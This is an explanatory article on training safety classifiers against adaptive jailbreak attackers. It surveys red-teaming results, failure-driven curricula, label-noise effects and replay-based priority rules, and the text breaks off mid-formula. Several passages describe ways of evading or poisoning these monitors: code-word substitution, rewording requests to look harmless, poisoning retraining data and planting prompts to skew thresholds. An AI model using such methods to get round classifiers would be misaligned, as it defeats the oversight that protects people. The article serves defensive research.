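# Prioritizing current failures when training safety classifiers against adaptive attackers

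## Safety classifiers and attackers who adapt to them

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange as harmful or allowed. Companies that offer large language models run these classifiers, also called guardrails or guard models, alongside the main model that writes the answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model's classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Flagged requests went to a less capable model instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

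People try to get past these classifiers, and some succeed. Developers collect the successful attacks and train the classifier on them, often giving extra weight to the kinds that currently work. It is an open question whether this makes a classifier more robust in general or only against the latest attacks.

### Where a classifier sits and how it reaches a verdict

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the main model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer as the main model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) combined the two. Both were language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples that another model wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

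An attacker can defeat this pair by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore tried an exchange classifier, which judges each piece of the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious gaps in it over 226,000 queries, roughly half the rate for the older pair (13 over 695,000), although a count of two leaves the size of the gain uncertain. A gap counted as serious if one attack drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

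Whatever it reads, the classifier computes a score. The simplest kind is a linear probe, a small classifier that works on the main model's own internal activations:

$$s(x) = \sigma(w \cdot \phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for the text $x$, training sets the weights $w$ and $b$, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. The system blocks the text when the score exceeds a threshold. An output classifier computes a new score at every token (a word or part of a word), and Sharma and colleagues' system stops the answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold.

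The operator chooses the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that their exchange classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They also built a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra compute but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through.

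Because the classifier is separate from the main model, its operator can change it quickly. Retraining a frontier language model is slow and expensive, and Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that its built-in safety training often lags months behind the latest attacks. They retrained their own small detector every week. Anthropic has also replaced classifiers around models already in use. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind its biology classifier and retraining it, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Separate classifiers also let a developer release one model as two products. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic presents the same underlying model under two names, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards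 in the version for the general public.

### The disguise and the request inside it

Misuse means using a model for something its provider forbids as harmful. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past the model's safeguards. Either can occur without the other. Someone may ask for malware in plain words, and a hobbyist may use a jailbreak to get harmless output.

Providers decide what counts as harmful, and where they draw the line is often debatable. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits, which security professionals also do in authorized tests. They also block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" as part of the safety margin. They should allow benign work such as debugging. Training labels therefore depend on the provider's policy, and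 when that policy changes, some labels that were correct become wrong.

Piet and colleagues split a malicious prompt into an exploit and a payload. The exploit is the wording that gets the request past the safeguards, and the payload is the harmful request itself. A universal jailbreak is an exploit that works with nearly any payload in a given domain. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need many reliable, detailed answers in a row for a task like producing a chemical weapon. Piet's team used this split to build a monitor that replaces the payload in a suspicious prompt with ten known harmful requests and checks how many different kinds of harmful answer come back.

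An attack family is a group of attacks that disguise a harmful request in the same way. Role-play prompts form one family, whatever the character or request, and prompts in languages that the safety training barely covered form another. How finely to divide attacks into families is a matter of judgement, and the choice affects how well a classifier appears to generalize. For example, a researcher who counts a reworded role-play prompt as a new family will credit the classifier with generalization for catching it.

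### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that a classifier screens 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier blocks, here 90%. The other 10% is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it blocks, here 1% (99 of 9,900). Even at this rate, more than half of the 189 blocked prompts are benign, because ordinary users far outnumber attackers. Piet and colleagues therefore also measure their detector at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

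An operator can raise the true positive rate by lowering the threshold, but this normally raises the false positive rate too and doesn't improve the classifier itself. A fair comparison between two versions of a classifier therefore uses their true positive rates at the same false positive rate.

Calculating these rates also requires knowing which inputs were harmful, and in live traffic this is often unknown. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations after each response. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both missed.

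The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past the defence, or the share of target requests for which at least one attempt does. In the table, the rate per attempt is 10% if the main model answers everything that reaches it, and lower if the model refuses some of the ten. The rate per target request can be very different. If an attacker tries ten disguises on the same request, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, about 65%.

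### A fixed set, a drifting crowd and an adaptive adversary

It is easiest to test a classifier against a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the work of Sharma and colleagues, reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, in which classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against the model from 86% to 4.4%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) also uses prompts that nobody had tuned against the defence, taken from public circulation. It justifies this choice well by pointing out that a defence needs no harder test if it fails against off-the-shelf attacks. Harder tests are still necessary for defences that pass.

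The attacks in real traffic change over time because users copy the ones that work. Piet and colleagues reconstructed ten months of this change from 2023, using votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks. They assumed that novices pick prompts in proportion to total votes, while experienced users follow those gaining votes fastest. The mix of attacks changed from month to month, and a detector that wasn't retrained slowly got worse, even though they assumed that no attacker knew of the detector or tried to evade it. Retraining the detector weekly on its own predictions, with no new human labels, reduced the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

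An adaptive adversary observes the defence and changes the attack in response. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to break a model guarded by its classifiers. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Conditions favoured the attackers, since they received an immediate automatic grade for each attempt and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the 4.4% measured on the prepared prompts gave little indication of how long the system would hold.

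The gap between results on fixed and adaptive attacks is wider for language models trained to resist attacks themselves, without a separate classifier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines MetaSecAlign, a defence for AI agents. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark, but it offered essentially no protection once the attacks adapted. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method aimed at jailbreaks, an attack trained with reinforcement learning reached a 100% success rate on a standard set of harmful requests.

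The same training scheme can therefore do well against many attackers whose methods change gradually but badly against an adversary who probes the detector. The weekly self-training of Piet and colleagues works because next week's attacks resemble last week's, so the detector gives them high scores, labels them correctly and learns their small differences. An adversary who can query the detector looks for attack prompts with low scores. The detector would label those benign, and the next round of training would reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues did not test such an adversary, but they warn that self-labelling fails when a completely novel attack appears.

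### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training puts the opponent inside the training process. For a safety classifier, the objective is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{p} \max_{e \in A} \ell\big(f_\theta(e(p)), 1\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{b}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(b), 0\big) \Big]$$

In this formula, $p$ is a harmful request, $e(p)$ is the same request inside a disguise $e$ from a set $A$, and $b$ is a benign input. The classifier $f_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ is small when the score is close to the right label, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily errors on benign inputs count.

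For each harmful request, developers find the disguise that the current classifier handles worst. They then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on these worst cases without causing the classifier to block benign inputs. Each adjustment can change which disguise is worst, so they have to repeat the search.

*The Attacker Moves Second* draws a lesson from image recognition. Training on precomputed attacks quickly failed against adaptive attackers. Optimizing the attacks during training gave meaningful robustness, but only against the space of attacks searched, which is $A$ in the formula. For images, $A$ can be all pixel changes within a small bound, which a computer can search efficiently. Nobody can list all the ways of rewording a request, so developers of text classifiers replace the true maximum with the worst attacks they have found.

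Thin coverage of $A$ measurably weakens a defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studies instructions that attackers hide in the material an AI agent reads. It reports that defences with low attack success rates on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. It attributes this partly to adversarial training, which stays brittle when the generated examples cover too few strategies.

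Developers must also decide what to train on next. A curriculum is any scheme that changes the mix of training examples as the classifier learns. In the classic curriculum, someone ranks the examples from easy to hard before training, and the order stays the same however the classifier performs. The classifier trains first on plain harmful requests, then on lightly disguised ones, then on elaborately disguised ones.

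A failure-driven curriculum prioritizes training examples according to the classifier's current errors. Suppose that the 100 harmful prompts in the table came from two families of 50, and that the classifier missed eight from family A and two from family B. A rule that divides the next round's attack examples in proportion to misses gives family A 80% of them. If the next test shows one miss in A and four in B, the shares become 20% and 80%. Developers use more refined formulas, but all of them define difficulty relative to the current classifier. A disguise that any human reader would see through can therefore get the highest priority if the classifier misses it.

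Several guardrails from 2026 work in roughly this way. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains its guard on the output of an attacker that also evolves, and reports an average true positive rate of 95.0% across nine benchmarks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) retrains on failures drawn from production traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead adds missed prompts to a knowledge base that the defence consults. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* criticizes such memories because they can store an attack only after it has occurred and generalize weakly to variants. The same criticism applies to retraining if the classifier merely memorizes its past failures.

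In June 2026, Anthropic repaired Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show whether such training works against attack families that the classifier wasn't trained on. The classifier might also overfit, blocking harmless inputs that resemble recent attacks while missing reworded versions of those attacks, or forget, letting through older attacks that it used to catch.

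## What counts as a failure mode and which failures are fit to train on

A failure mode is a recurring kind of error. When a safety classifier misses an attack, its developers want to correct the failure mode behind it, but a single missed attack usually fits several. If a user gets a phishing email by asking for a scene from a play, the classifier may be weak on plays, on fiction in general or on phishing. The developers' diagnosis determines which examples they add to the next round of training.

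### One prompt, a template, a cluster or a harm category

Suppose a failure pool holds 20 missed prompts. Twelve ask for a scene from a play in which a character explains something harmful (four about phishing emails, four about counterfeit money and four about fake IDs). The other eight ask for phishing emails in ordinary office language. The developers can write new examples for only one failure mode. The largest group is play scenes if they sort the misses by format and phishing if they sort by topic, with 12 misses either way, so how they define a failure mode determines which examples they write.

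| Unit | New examples the developers write | What the classifier learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Copies and light rewordings of the worst miss | To block that text | It memorizes names and phrases |
| Attack template | Plays about many kinds of harm | To find a harmful request inside a play | It blocks harmless plays |
| Cluster of similar errors | Texts that resemble a group of misses | Whatever the group has in common | The group mixes disguise and topic |
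| Harm category | Phishing requests in many wordings | To recognize phishing | It still misses plays about fake IDs |

With clusters, nobody needs to name the failure modes in advance. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used software to group the errors of a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Sorting failures into categories helps with false positives as well as misses. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found harmless topics that their classifier tended to block, added them to its written rules and retrained it, which reduced false positives. Training on harmless categories also improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that cleanly separates harmless questions from harmful ones can run at a lower threshold without blocking more harmless questions.

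### New disguises and new harms

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, which describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production, divides failures into two types. In a failure of form, a familiar harmful request is worded in an unfamiliar way, such as in classical Chinese. In a failure of content, the wording is ordinary but the harm is new to the classifier, as when a bank's customers asked for help with gambling and the guardrail let the requests through.

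Failures of content are harder to notice because the prompts don't look like attacks. Sangfor compared its system with AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. AdaptiveGuard's detector did not flag two of three new harm categories. On misinformation about territorial sovereignty, AdaptiveGuard had an F1 score of 19 out of 100, while Sangfor's guardrail scored 99 after a round of training on that category. (F1 combines the share of harmful inputs that a classifier blocks with the share of its blocks that are correct.) Sangfor chose the threats and drew the test sets from its own traffic, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

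The two types also need different training data. For a new disguise, Sangfor's system applies the disguise to harmful and benign requests from ten harm categories, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the disguise itself as harmful. For a new harm, the system keeps the topic fixed and varies the request, for example by pairing instructions for gambling with information that discourages gambling. Developers who mistake one type for the other will train on data that doesn't address the failure. If they respond to a phishing request in classical Chinese by writing more phishing requests in modern Chinese, the new data will contain no examples of the disguise.

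### From a successful attack to a training example

Before adding a prompt that got past the classifier to the failure pool, developers need to check that the disguised prompt still carries the harmful intent, that the protected model gave harmful help, that the label is right, and that the prompt isn't a near-copy of one already in the pool.

Attackers can reword a request until it no longer shows harmful intent. Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers to get answers to ten forbidden questions and graded the answers automatically against lists of expected details. The two main strategies in the highest-scoring reports were rewording the question until it looked innocuous and drawing out answers so long that they matched many items on the list. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the testers had mostly beaten the grading rather than the classifiers. A developer who added such prompts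 to the training data as harmful would teach the classifier to block ordinary technical questions.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a prompt that passes a filter must still elicit something harmful. Automatic graders often misjudge whether it did. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human labels. In one set of 330 non-refusals, humans counted only 73 as successful attacks. Of the answers in this set that the grader from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, marked as successful, humans had labeled more than a third as failures. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) checked each step of an answer against web sources and reclassified 22% to 51% of sampled "successes" as invalid on three of four benchmarks. This method still accepted 42% of a set of answers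 that models had deliberately made wrong, though the five other graders tested accepted 57% to 96%.

Graders can also miss successful attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 answers, and counting those as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate against each defence by 7 to 9 percentage points. These studies all concern measurement, but a developer who uses the same graders to fill a failure pool will carry the same errors into the training data.

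How to judge whether an attack succeeded depends on the type of harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that help with a dangerous activity may need to be correct and usable to count as a success, while for harassment the text itself may be enough.

Labels are least reliable on adversarial prompts, which matter most when training against adaptive attackers. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guardrails, and agreed with the original label on 72.5%. Among the prompts originally labelled safe, they judged 18.7% of the adversarial ones harmful, compared with 7.0% of the ordinary ones.

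Selecting the prompts a classifier fails on raises the share of label errors in the training data. Suppose 200 of 10,000 prompts are mislabelled, and the classifier gives the correct verdict on 95% of both the mislabelled and the correctly labelled prompts. It makes 490 real errors on the 9,800 correctly labelled prompts. It also correctly disagrees with the label on 190 of the mislabelled prompts, and these count as failures too. Label errors therefore make up 2% of the data but 28% of the apparent failures. Training then removes some of the real errors, while the mislabelled prompts continue to count as failures and are given more weight.

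Several teams therefore require agreement between judges. Kazoom and colleagues keep a failure only if all three judge models confirm its label. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) accepts a label when language models from three different companies agree, and sends the remaining items to a second phase. For a guard that protects AI agents, *AgentRedBench* (2026) counts a tool's response as an attack only if it came from a compromised source and contained attack content. The guard was trained on the 660 attacks that remained and 3,070 benign examples.

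Near-copies distort the count of failures. If one person sends 500 variants of a prompt, that campaign looks like the classifier's largest failure mode. If some variants go into the training set and others into the test set, the classifier will appear to generalize when it has only memorized. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) removes duplicates, keeps all variants from one campaign in either the training set or the test set, and limits how many examples any source can contribute. It mainly revises written rules instead of retraining the classifier, but the same precautions apply to retraining.

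### Anthropic's automated red-teaming pipeline

The most detailed public account of filtering comes from Sharma and colleagues, who described in January 2025 how they generated attacks on their own system. They gave descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a set of forbidden questions to a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model outlined a conversation of several turns and then filled in the text.

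To decide whether an attack had succeeded, prompted language models also checked whether the target's answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful under a specific definition. Successful attacks went into a pool, from which the system drew examples to guide its next attempts.

Sharma and colleagues first trained the classifier on everything that passed these two checks, and it began to block harmless prompts too often. They also found that many of the "successful" attacks didn't get an answer to the forbidden question, only a response that was harmful by the definition and loosely related to it. These attacks weren't effective jailbreaks, and training on them added noise that lowered the classifier's performance on their automated tests.

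They then added an overlap filter. For each attack, they had the helpful-only model answer the original, undisguised forbidden question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the attack's answer covered the same main ideas as this reference answer, in similar depth, accurately and with the same focus. They kept attacks that failed this test out of the training data.

The pipeline produced only harmful examples, so Sharma and colleagues added a nearly equal number of benign conversations about the same dangerous subjects, such as one about whether international law bans chemical weapons. Without them, the classifier could have learned to block any conversation about those subjects. The pipeline's attacks and these benign conversations together generally made up less than 2% of the training samples.

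This red-teaming data improved the prototype classifiers that the paid testers attacked. The Sonnet-based prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, but the data can't be the main reason, since an improved version that also included such data refused about 1.7%. Sharma and colleagues left the data out of their next system, which covered chemical weapons, because early experiments showed that its "benign" examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisier. The classifiers that stopped most of the prepared jailbreaks in Anthropic's automated test were therefore trained without it. Where it was used, the data made up under 2% of training, so the pipeline also provides little evidence about schemes in which current failures make up a large part of each batch.

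Later accounts emphasize attacks that people have found more than earlier ones did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, says that the company had started implementing automated red-teaming. It also says that staff sort new jailbreaks by severity, a language model writes many similar examples, and the company retrains the classifier within days to weeks. The method comes from *Rapid Response* (2024), which found that writing more variants of each attack generally improved the defence, most of all when developers fine-tuned a guard model on them. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still trained on synthetic data made the same way as in 2025 and listed automated red-teaming among possible future improvements, which suggests that it was not yet a major source of their training data.

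### Weak attacks, contested labels and missing context

Some disguises get past the classifier but make the model's answers much worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Anthropic thinks jailbreaks that degrade the model's performance this much are unlikely to help an attacker.

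That justifies giving such an attack low priority, but not deleting it. Because the two disguises reduce accuracy by different amounts, Cunningham and colleagues infer that attackers can probably find others that reduce it less. The correct label also depends on what the classifier reads. The prompt still expresses harmful intent, so it remains a valid example for an input classifier, but a garbled answer is a bad example of harmful output. Wu and colleagues similarly accept that a wrong answer can be a policy failure if the model should have refused.

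Dual-use questions cause a different problem. Suppose three judges disagree about whether to allow a question about how criminals exploit a known software flaw. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three sources of such disagreement: a judge may have misapplied the instructions, the policy may be ambiguous, or the judges may hold different values. The developers should correct the label in the first case and rewrite the rule in the second. In the third, the provider has to choose which values to follow. If the developers give the question more weight before the disagreement is resolved, they train the classifier on an arbitrary verdict.

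Requiring judges to be unanimous avoids this by discarding the question, but it also discards many examples that show where the boundary lies. Some developers keep these examples under a separate label. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains its guardrail with a "borderline" class between safe and unsafe. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), whose guard models handle images as well as text, labels a request safe or unsafe only when three existing guards agree, and uses three levels in between to record disagreement. Anthropic's rules for its classifiers also include a middle class for uses that could be permissible but are relevant to a threat.

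No reweighting can fix a failure if the classifier doesn't see the information it needs. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could have the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words. A classifier that reads only the answer then sees a text that might just as well be innocent. Suppose that a share $q$ of the exchanges containing this text is harmful, and that developers give the harmful ones $k$ times the normal weight. With the usual training loss, the best possible score is

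$$s^* = \frac{kq}{kq + (1 - q)}$$

If one exchange in ten is harmful, the score is 0.1 without extra weight and 0.5 when $k$ is 9. The score rises equally for the nine harmless exchanges, because the classifier can't tell them apart from the harmful one. The remedy is to use an exchange classifier, which also takes the prompt as input.

### Poisoned traffic and human confirmation

When developers fill the failure pool from live traffic, any user can contribute to the training data, including an attacker who wants to damage the classifier. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 1% of the training set could make a retrained classifier block nearly all harmless queries of a chosen kind, or miss most harmful ones that had a chosen feature. The attackers could change only the jailbreaks they submitted, and had no access to labels or benign data. A language model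 that screened the submissions missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. Screening helps, but an attacker who submits enough items will get some through.

The benign part of the pool needs protection too, especially if developers use it to set the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested this with linear probes whose threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of 1,000 benign prompts, or ten prompts. When the experimenters planted ten harmful, high-scoring prompts among the benign ones, these filled the allowance and pushed the threshold above the score of every real benign prompt. The probes then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% before. Prompts that users report as false alarms may be useful for training once someone has checked them, but outsiders should not be able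 to add to the set that fixes the threshold.

Developers can also limit the effect of a single report. *LiSA* (2026) updates a guardrail's memory and leaves the guardrail fixed. It treats user corrections as sparse and possibly wrong, and applies a broad rule only when enough evidence supports it. *Persona Guardrail* records where each example came from and prevents the component that proposes a change from editing labels or approving its own proposal.

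At Sangfor, a person must confirm each new threat before training starts. Software groups unusual conversations, and once a group has at least 30, staff review it and decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask, or noise. Confirming a threat and preparing the examples takes about 2 hours of a 16- to 24-hour round. The company's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* argues that human confirmation makes the loop hard to poison, but its experiments measure accuracy and speed and don't include a poisoning attempt.

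Human confirmation is not enough on its own. Someone with several accounts could send 30 similar messages, so the review works better alongside limits on each source. Staff approve a few dozen examples, from which language models write about 4,000 training texts, and Sangfor relies on automatic checks to catch wrong labels in those texts. The attack also keeps working while staff confirm the failure. Some repairs still need staff. Of 15 new threats between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 and failed twice on the other, an attack in a language in which the models writing the training data were weak.

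## Rules that give current failures more weight

After checking the examples in the failure pool, developers must decide how much of the next training round each one should take up. A priority rule is a formula that calculates an example's or attack family's share of the training data from its record.

### The argument for prioritizing failures

The argument for prioritizing current failures is that training on attacks the classifier already catches barely changes its weights, and attackers use whatever gets through. Training should therefore focus on the attacks the classifier currently misses. Both premises and the conclusion can be disputed.

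Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, following the gradient of the loss. For a linear probe with the usual loss, the gradient for one example is

$$\nabla_w \ell = (s(x) - y)\,\phi(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is the score, $y$ is the correct label (1 for harmful, 0 for benign) and $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations. A harmful prompt with a score of 0.99 is 0.01 away from its label, and one with a score of 0.20 is 0.80 away. If their activations are of similar size, the missed prompt changes the weights 80 times as much. Developers who sample evenly from a pool of mostly caught attacks therefore spend most of their computation on examples that teach the classifier very little.

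However, the small gradients from prompts the classifier already catches also help it keep catching them. Eighty caught prompts with scores of 0.99 can together offset one missed prompt that pushes the weights in another direction. If developers drop the 80, nothing in the training data counteracts a change that raises the score of the missed prompt and lowers the scores of the others. The classifier may then miss attacks it used to catch, and the developers won't know until they test those attacks again.

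Suppose a classifier misses 90% of attacks from family A, 30% from family B and 2% from family C. An attacker who knows these rates will use A and succeed 90% of the time, and improving the classifier on B or C will not change that.

Real attackers know less and differ from one another. Many copy whatever is popular, as Piet and colleagues assumed of novices. If 5% of attacks come from A, 15% from B and 80% from C, then in every 100 attacks, A and B each succeed 4.5 times and C succeeds 1.6 times, so B deserves as much attention as A. B may deserve more if A is a disguise that makes the model's answers much worse, like the two that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

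One objection to this conclusion is that the weak point moves once developers patch it. A round of training on A may cut its miss rate to 5%, leaving B as the family with the highest miss rate. Priorities calculated before that round would then be out of date.

The conclusion also assumes that training can fix the failures with the highest error. Schaul and colleagues introduced the best-known priority rule in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which describes the ideal criterion as how much a system in its current state can learn from an example. Nobody can observe this directly, so the method uses error as a substitute, and the paper warns that error can be a poor estimate. For example, an output classifier that sees only harmless code words will keep making errors on them however often it trains on them.

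### Sampling in proportion to error

Schaul and colleagues designed their rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. The agent stores its past steps and trains on them again. The error $\delta_i$ of a stored step is the gap between the agent's estimate of future reward before the step and its revised estimate afterwards. The priority is $p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number that gives every step some chance of selection. The probability of replaying step $i$ is

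$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, every step has the same chance, and at 1, each step's chance is proportional to its priority.

A developer can apply the same formula to attack families by using the miss rate as the priority. With $\alpha = 1$, the families in the example get shares of 0.74, 0.25 and 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.5$, which takes the square root of each miss rate, the shares become 0.58, 0.33 and 0.09.

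The exponent matters because the system updates a stored error only when it replays that step. If it always replayed the step with the largest stored error, a step whose error once looked small might not be replayed for a long time, even if the agent had since become worse at it. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) adds that noisy error estimates make this greedy approach less stable, and argues that sampling in proportion to error leads to overfitting. An exponent below 1 makes sampling favor large errors less strongly. New steps have no known error, so the greedy method that Schaul and colleagues tested gives them the highest priority, which ensures that the agent trains on each at least once. For a safety classifier, the equivalent is to give each newly confirmed attack high priority for one round before measuring how the classifier does on it.

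*Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay* (2020) also describes a version based on rank, with $p_i = 1/\text{rank}(i)$. The family with the highest miss rate gets a weight of 1, the next 1/2 and the next 1/3, so their shares are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. These shares would be the same if A's miss rate were 0.50 instead of 0.90. Developers who use ranks assume that the order of the miss rates is reliable but their exact size is not.

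As a simple safeguard, developers can reserve part of the data for even sampling. If they divide 90% of the attack examples in proportion to error and 10% equally, C's share rises from 0.02 to about 0.05. In a round with 4,000 attack examples, C would get roughly 190 instead of 66.

Prioritized replay also includes a correction for uneven sampling. Each example's loss is multiplied by an importance weight,

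$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \cdot P(i)}\right)^{\beta} \Big/ \max_j w_j$$

where $N$ is the number of stored examples and dividing by the maximum keeps every weight at or below 1. With $\beta = 0$ there is no correction, and with $\beta = 1$ the correction is complete. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a schedule in which $\beta$ rises from a small value to 1 during training.

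The choice of $\beta$ determines which objective the classifier is trained on. Suppose the developers sample A, B and C in proportion to error and then correct completely. Each example from A counts one forty-fifth as much as an example from C, which exactly cancels the extra sampling, so on average the classifier trains as if all three families had equal shares. The prioritization still affects how noisy each step is. Full correction suits developers who want good average performance on a known mix of attacks. Developers who expect attackers to concentrate on the weakest family should correct only partly or not at all, so that this family keeps some or all of its extra weight.

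### Learnability and mislabelled examples

The learnability rule favours families on which the classifier sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. It weights each family by its miss rate multiplied by its catch rate, $e(1-e)$, which is highest when $e$ is 0.5. In the example, A gets a share of 0.28, B gets 0.66 and C gets 0.06. Most of the effort therefore moves from the family with the most misses to the one with an intermediate miss rate.

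The case for this rule is strongest in reinforcement learning. Many current methods have a model attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all attempts have the same outcome, none is reinforced. With eight independent attempts that can only pass or fail, the probability of identical outcomes is 85% at a failure rate of 0.02, 43% at 0.90 and 6% at 0.30.

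The argument applies less well to a classifier that trains on labelled examples. Even if the classifier misses every attack in a family, the labels show which way to move the scores, and the gradients are as large as they can be. Yet such a family has a learnability weight of zero, so a completely new attack that always works would get no training data. Developers who use this rule therefore need to give every family a minimum share of the training data.

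Learnability weights have an advantage when some labels are wrong, because mislabelled examples keep a high error while the errors on other examples fall. Suppose a pool of 1,000 examples contains 20 with wrong labels, and the average error (the distance between score and label) on those 20 is 0.95. Early in training, when the average error on the other 980 is 0.10, sampling in proportion to error makes the mislabelled examples 16% of the training data. When the average error on the correctly labelled examples has fallen to 0.02, that share rises to 49%. It would then be about 12% with square-root weights and 5% with learnability weights.

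The top of an error-based ranking therefore becomes less reliable as the classifier improves. Developers should recheck the labels of examples that stay near the top for several rounds. They shouldn't simply delete these examples, because a difficult attack with a correct label can also stay near the top that long.

### Staleness, boosting and the weakest family

Prioritized level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel proposed in 2021, chooses among game levels for an agent to practise on. It combines a rank-based priority with a measure of how long ago the agent last played each level:

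$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{rank}(i)^{-1/\tau}}{\sum_j \text{rank}(j)^{-1/\tau}} + \rho\,\frac{c - c_i}{\sum_j (c - c_j)}$$

The rule ranks each level by the size of the agent's recent errors on it, and $\tau$ controls how strongly it favours the top ranks. Here $c$ is the current round, $c_i$ is the round in which the level last came up, and $\rho$ sets how much the time since then counts. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1, $\tau$ is 1, and families A, B and C last appeared in training 1, 2 and 7 rounds ago. Their shares are then 0.50, 0.27 and 0.23. The classifier rarely misses C, but C gets more than under the rank rule alone because its error record is the oldest. Developers who use this rule do some extra training on old families to find out whether the classifier still handles them.

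Boosting, an older way to emphasize errors, combines many weak classifiers into one strong one. After each round, AdaBoost, the standard version, reweights the training examples so that the ones the latest classifier got wrong carry exactly half of the total weight. The final classification is a weighted vote of all the classifiers, so the early ones, which learned the easy cases, still count. Developers who copy the reweighting but keep only the latest classifier no longer have the early ones to help with those cases.

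AdaBoost belongs to a group of methods called multiplicative weights. For attack families, the update is

$$q_g^{(t+1)} \propto q_g^{(t)} \exp\!\big(\eta\, e_g^{(t)}\big)$$

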